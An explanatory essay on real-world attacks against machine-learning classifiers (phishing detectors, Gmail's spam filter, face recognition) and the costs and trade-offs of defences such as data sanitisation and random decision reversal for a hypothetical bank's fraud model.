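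Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a security company's phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to recognise logos, compare pages and find login forms. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and could not classify 9,174 of them with confidence, so it passed these to human analysts. The researchers had to look through 4,600 screenshots of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The other 4,500 were unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had changed its logo.

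Phishers used simple tricks on the 100 pages, sometimes more than one per page. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name entirely on 16. None of these tricks requires computing a model's gradient, and phishers have used similar ones for decades against software that reads text in images.

However, nobody can tell from a finished page how its maker designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that only the attacker could settle the question, and in the slides for a 2023 talk they wrote, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their sample also contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it excluded pages that the detector confidently judged safe, which would include the most successful attacks. The study is good evidence that simple tricks can confuse a commercial detector, but it cannot establish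 that phishers never use more advanced methods.

The tricks also make a page less convincing to its victims. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed screenshots to 470 people who knew that some were phishing pages. Participants recognised 63% of the evasive pages from Apruzzese and colleagues' collection, compared with 51% of ordinary phishing pages. A phisher would still benefit from using an evasive page if the detector blocked the ordinary version. Yuan and colleagues also made their own evasive pages. Participants recognised 85% of those with added spelling mistakes, but only 50% to 56% of those with other changes, such as a new background. Phishers could therefore get past some detectors without making more victims suspicious.

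### False reports to Gmail

The clearest public account of criminals trying to poison a classifier comes from Google. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Bursztein does not report whether any of the four large attempts changed the filter's decisions, or by how much. The count also includes only large attempts that Google noticed. A slower campaign, spread over more accounts, might have looked like ordinary users correcting mistakes.

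The account still matters because some researchers doubt that outsiders poison classifiers at all. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed eight supposedly real attacks and found no poisoning by anyone with limited knowledge of the model. They call such attacks unrealistic for the average company. But the Gmail spammers could label training data with a button, so they needed no knowledge of the model. The difference may arise because Raff and colleagues took most of their cases from a list kept by MITRE and left out attacks that relied on human effort alone.

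Bank customers have no equivalent of email's "not spam" button. Lunghi and colleagues, one of whom works for the payment company Worldline, also consider it extremely difficult for fraudsters, even many working together, to add enough payments to influence a model, because payment systems process so many each day. This argument is good for attacks on the whole model but weaker for attacks on a rare type of payment, where a few dozen false labels can be enough.

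Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples any one user or internet address can supply, comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and not launching a classifier that fails on a carefully checked set of attacks and normal content. None of these precautions requires discarding records just because they are unusual.

### Fake faces

Chinese authorities use tax invoices to track payments, and criminals got past a face-recognition check to issue fake ones. They prepared videos of faces nodding and opening their mouths, according to ID Tech Wire's *Fraudsters Use Deepfake Biometrics to Hack China’s Taxation System*, and used a special phone costing 1,650 yuan to feed the videos to the system in place of the camera's picture.

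The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that the invoices had a total value of US$76.2 million. Raff and colleagues write that the group obtained $77 million, but the face value of a fake invoice is not the amount its maker earns.

This attack fits a broad definition of evasion, because the criminals changed the input and a trained classifier gave the wrong answer. But they replaced the camera rather than searching for a small change to the input that would make the model misclassify it. Neither data sanitisation nor response perturbation would have helped, though a check that the video came from the phone's camera might have. Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints, or registering in person for a digital key.

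Similar cases have continued, according to the OECD's incident monitor, which publishes AI-generated summaries of news reports. A man in Nanjing bought personal data on 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan, or about 700 yuan per account, and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison (OECD, *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud*, 2025). In Qingdao, police broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 fake face videos for other fraudsters (OECD, *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China*, 2026). A student in Changsha bought forgery tools online and helped to steal more than 50,000 yuan from bank accounts (OECD, *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China*, 2026).

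These cases are public because the police caught someone, so they cannot be used to estimate how many other attacks succeeded. They show that criminals can buy an attack on a classifier without understanding how it works. None of the reports involves a card-fraud score.

### What practitioners report

Surveys can reveal incidents that never became public. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Some reported evasion or poisoning, but ordinary security problems, such as botnets and stolen computing resources, were a larger concern. Only about seven participants (5%) worked in finance and insurance.

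*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a larger survey of 271 practitioners, found that the conditions for all six attacks it covered, including evasion, poisoning and model extraction, exist in real systems. It describes these attacks as relevant in practice, but this does not mean that anyone has carried them out.

More recent surveys add little. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, far too few to estimate how common attacks are, and recruited some of them at a conference in 2023. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. If awareness depends on security training, a company without it may report no attacks because nobody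 was looking for them.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that relatively few incidents are documented and that attackers strongly prefer cheaper methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. These conclusions are partly based on Apruzzese and colleagues' study, so they are not independent confirmation.

### Losing a new fraud scheme

This evidence is too limited for a bank to estimate how much fraud the two defences would prevent, but their costs are easier to estimate.

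Data sanitisation that drops the most anomalous 5% of each class removes 49,900 genuine records and 100 of the 2,000 fraud records from the invented bank's data. New kinds of fraud are unusual, so the filter is likely to remove them. Losing 100 fraud records at random would hardly affect the model.

Suppose 60 of the frauds belong to a new scheme in which thieves buy gift cards through a food-delivery app. Random removal would lose about three of them. A filter that measures distance from the centre of the fraud class could remove all 60, leaving the next model with no examples of the scheme. If a model trained on these frauds would have caught 80% of them and the model trained without them catches none, the filter causes another 48 missed frauds per million payments and lowers recall from 80% to 77.6%.

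A nearest-neighbour filter would probably keep the 60 frauds, for the same reason that it keeps tight groups of poisoned records.

The bank could ask an analyst to check the 100 frauds before dropping them. At ten minutes each, this would take about 17 hours, which is reasonable if it keeps a new fraud scheme from being deleted. Checking the 49,900 genuine payments at the same speed would take more than 8,300 hours, or nearly five years of one person's work.

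### Reversing one decision in a hundred

Altering only the reported scores would not affect a thief at a checkout, so suppose the bank randomly reverses 1% of its decisions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds blocked | 1,600 | 1,588 |
| Frauds approved | 400 | 412 |
| Genuine payments declined | 4,990 | 14,870 |
| Genuine payments approved | 993,010 | 983,130 |
| Share of blocked payments that are fraudulent | 24% | 10% |

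The reversals add about 9,930 false declines and let through 16 frauds that the classifier had blocked. By chance, they also approve 50 genuine payments that it had declined and block four frauds that it had missed. Honest customers bear nearly all the harm because almost every payment is genuine.

If a missed fraud costs the bank €100 and a false decline costs €10, the bank's mistakes cost €89,900 per million payments before the reversals and €189,900 after them. To offset the extra €100,000, the reversals would have to prevent 1,000 successful frauds, but the bank sees only 2,000 attempts. Under the same assumptions, losing the gift-card scheme would cost €4,800.

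The reversals would also do little to mislead a thief. If 70% of headphone purchases pass without them, 69.6% pass with them, a difference too small for a thief to measure. If the bank makes a new random choice at every attempt, a thief who submits a blocked payment ten times has nearly a 10% chance of getting it through, so the bank would also have to limit retries.

The bank would reverse fewer decisions if it did so only for payments that score near the threshold. If there are 1,000 such payments and the bank decides them at random, about 500 decisions would change instead of 10,000.

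Some systems already confuse attackers without making deliberate mistakes. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook stops spam with four layers that check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, suspicious activity and forbidden content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them. The system may also respond to the same input in different ways, for example by removing a post, showing a CAPTCHA, or waiting to see what happens next. A bank could ask for extra confirmation instead of declining a doubtful payment. This would inconvenience honest customers but still let them pay.

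### Costs that are harder to price

Altered scores can be expensive for the shops that buy them. A score is calibrated if it matches the true probability, so that 5% of payments scoring 0.05 are fraudulent. Suppose a shop earns €50 on a genuine order for a €400 phone and loses €350 on a fraudulent one. It should accept the order if the probability of fraud is below 12.5%. At 5%, its expected profit is

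0.95 × €50 − 0.05 × €350 = €30.

With the settings used earlier, the reverse sigmoid changes this order's score to 0.19, the lowest value it can return, so a shop that trusted the scores would refuse every order. Rounding to one decimal place does far less damage. The shop would see 0.1 for any score between 0.05 and 0.15 and accept the order, at an expected loss of at most €10.

Data sanitisation can also spoil calibration, and honest people with unusual habits are the most likely to suffer. A missed fraud costs the bank €100 and a false decline costs €10, so it should decline a payment when the probability of fraud is above about 9%. Suppose 1,000 payments are large purchases in countries where the customer has never shopped before, and 60 of them are fraudulent. The true rate is 6%, so the bank should approve them. If the filter drops half of the 940 genuine payments as anomalies but keeps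 the frauds, which look like other frauds, the model learns a rate of 11% and the bank declines all 1,000. This stops €6,000 of fraud but causes 940 false declines, which cost €9,400. The people turned away are mostly travellers and recent migrants, and some may have no other way to pay. The harm to them would barely show in the overall false-decline rate, because 940 is less than 0.1% of the bank's payments.

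Random reversals affect all payments at the same rate, so customers who make more payments are more likely to have one declined. A customer who makes 40 payments a month has a 33% chance of at least one random decline, compared with 5% for a customer who makes five.

The bank may also have to explain a decline. After the random reversals, about 60% of declines would be payments that the classifier had approved. An employee who looked up such a payment would find a low score and no reason for the decline. The bank could not truthfully tell the customer that the amount was suspicious, and it would struggle to defend a random choice. Neither explanation would help the bank's staff find errors in the model.

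Filtering also delays retraining. A filter that relies on a preliminary model requires training twice, and checking the removed records takes even longer. If the bank handles its million payments in a month and the gift-card scheme brings 60 frauds in that time, each extra week before retraining exposes the bank to another 14 frauds.

Finally, false declines create work for staff. If one in five of the 9,930 customers whose payments the bank declined at random phoned to complain, and each call took five minutes, the calls would take about 165 hours.

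### Prepare for the strongest attacker or the likeliest?

Many security researchers think a company should prepare for the strongest plausible attacker. They have good reasons to distrust the lack of known attacks, since the available records miss most of what a skilled attacker would do. Attackers also change their methods when a company blocks the easy ones. Raff and colleagues oppose expensive defences for most companies, but accept that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option if a company improves only its ordinary security. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend acting before such attacks become common, because the damage could be large.

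Attacks can also become easier. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, which returned scores. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winners used only 320 queries, but they were two experts who submitted their last attempt on day 42, partly because they were waiting to see how others did. One person working alone used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Another team made 9,982 queries, apparently with an automated method that required little human effort. If queries are free, automation saves an attacker skilled labour. AI tools that write and test code have since reduced that labour further, so similar attacks would probably take less working time today than in 2021.

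Criminals can share the expense as well. Bursztein describes black-market services that disguise malicious files and guarantee that antivirus programs won't detect them. The Qingdao network sold fake faces in much the same way.

People who favour an economic approach reply that a company has a limited budget and already faces attacks that work. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why anyone should prioritise adversarial examples when so many other, more common attacks already avoid detection. They also point out that little of the research reflects working systems. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 89% considered only neural networks, 63% tested on images, just 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion, and a fifth included experiments on real systems.

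Raff and colleagues express the economic argument as a formula. Let p be the share of predictions that are attacks, A the accuracy of an ordinary model, and z the accuracy that a more robust model gives up. If c_a is the cost of a successful attack and c_n the cost of an ordinary mistake, the two models cost the same to run when

c_a · p · (A − z) = c_n · (1 − p) · z.

The left side is the benefit of resisting attacks, and the right side is the harm from the extra mistakes. In the example, both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, and 1% of predictions are attacks. The robust model is worth using only if it is at least 94.05% accurate.

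Suppose 200 of the invented bank's million payments are frauds adapted to get past the model, and each costs ten times as much as a false decline. The formula allows the robust model about 2,000 extra mistakes, assuming that every attack beats the ordinary model and that the robust one handles attacks as well as any other payment. If the robust model stopped only half of the attacks, the limit would be about 1,000. The random reversals, with a net 9,880 false declines, would far exceed the limit even if they stopped every attack.

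The formula also leaves out training. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. That figure comes from neural networks for images, and the tree models many banks use take much less computation to train.

The answer depends heavily on p, which few companies know. Raff and colleagues classify attacks as realistic or unrealistic using their own judgement of how likely each one is. They make exceptions to their general advice for governments, companies that supply models to others, and banks, where successful attacks pay so well. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that researchers should test against attackers with perfect knowledge, but they object to companies spending money to defend against every attack that such tests reveal.

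Preparing for the strongest attacker makes the most sense where a single successful attack can be very large or easy to repeat, or where attackers can study the model privately. Raff and colleagues describe how people took apart the antivirus program Cylance and found text that its list of trusted files relied on. Adding this text to malicious files made the program accept them. Limiting queries would not have helped, because anyone could buy the program and test it at home. Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies. At a bank, the equivalent would be a stolen copy of the fraud model, or a data supplier able to change training labels.

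Basing defence spending on observed attacks makes more sense when the thief loses a card with each attempt and learns only whether it was approved, and when the bank can limit losses and retrain its detector quickly. Most ordinary card fraud meets these conditions. A bank could also justify defending against an unlikely attack if the defence costs almost nothing, as with limiting how many labels one customer can supply.

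A bank can collect some of the missing facts itself. Raff and colleagues recommend thoroughly checking a random sample of predictions, which puts an upper limit on p. Because fraud is so rare, the sample has to be very large. If the bank checked 3,000 approved payments and found no adapted fraud, it could be 95% confident only that there were fewer than about 1,000 cases among its 993,410 approvals. Reducing that limit to 100 would take about 30,000 checks. The bank would learn more per check by looking at approved payments made soon after a decline on the same card or at the same shop, where a thief adapting to the classifier is most likely to appear. This search would miss a thief who switched both card and shop after each decline.
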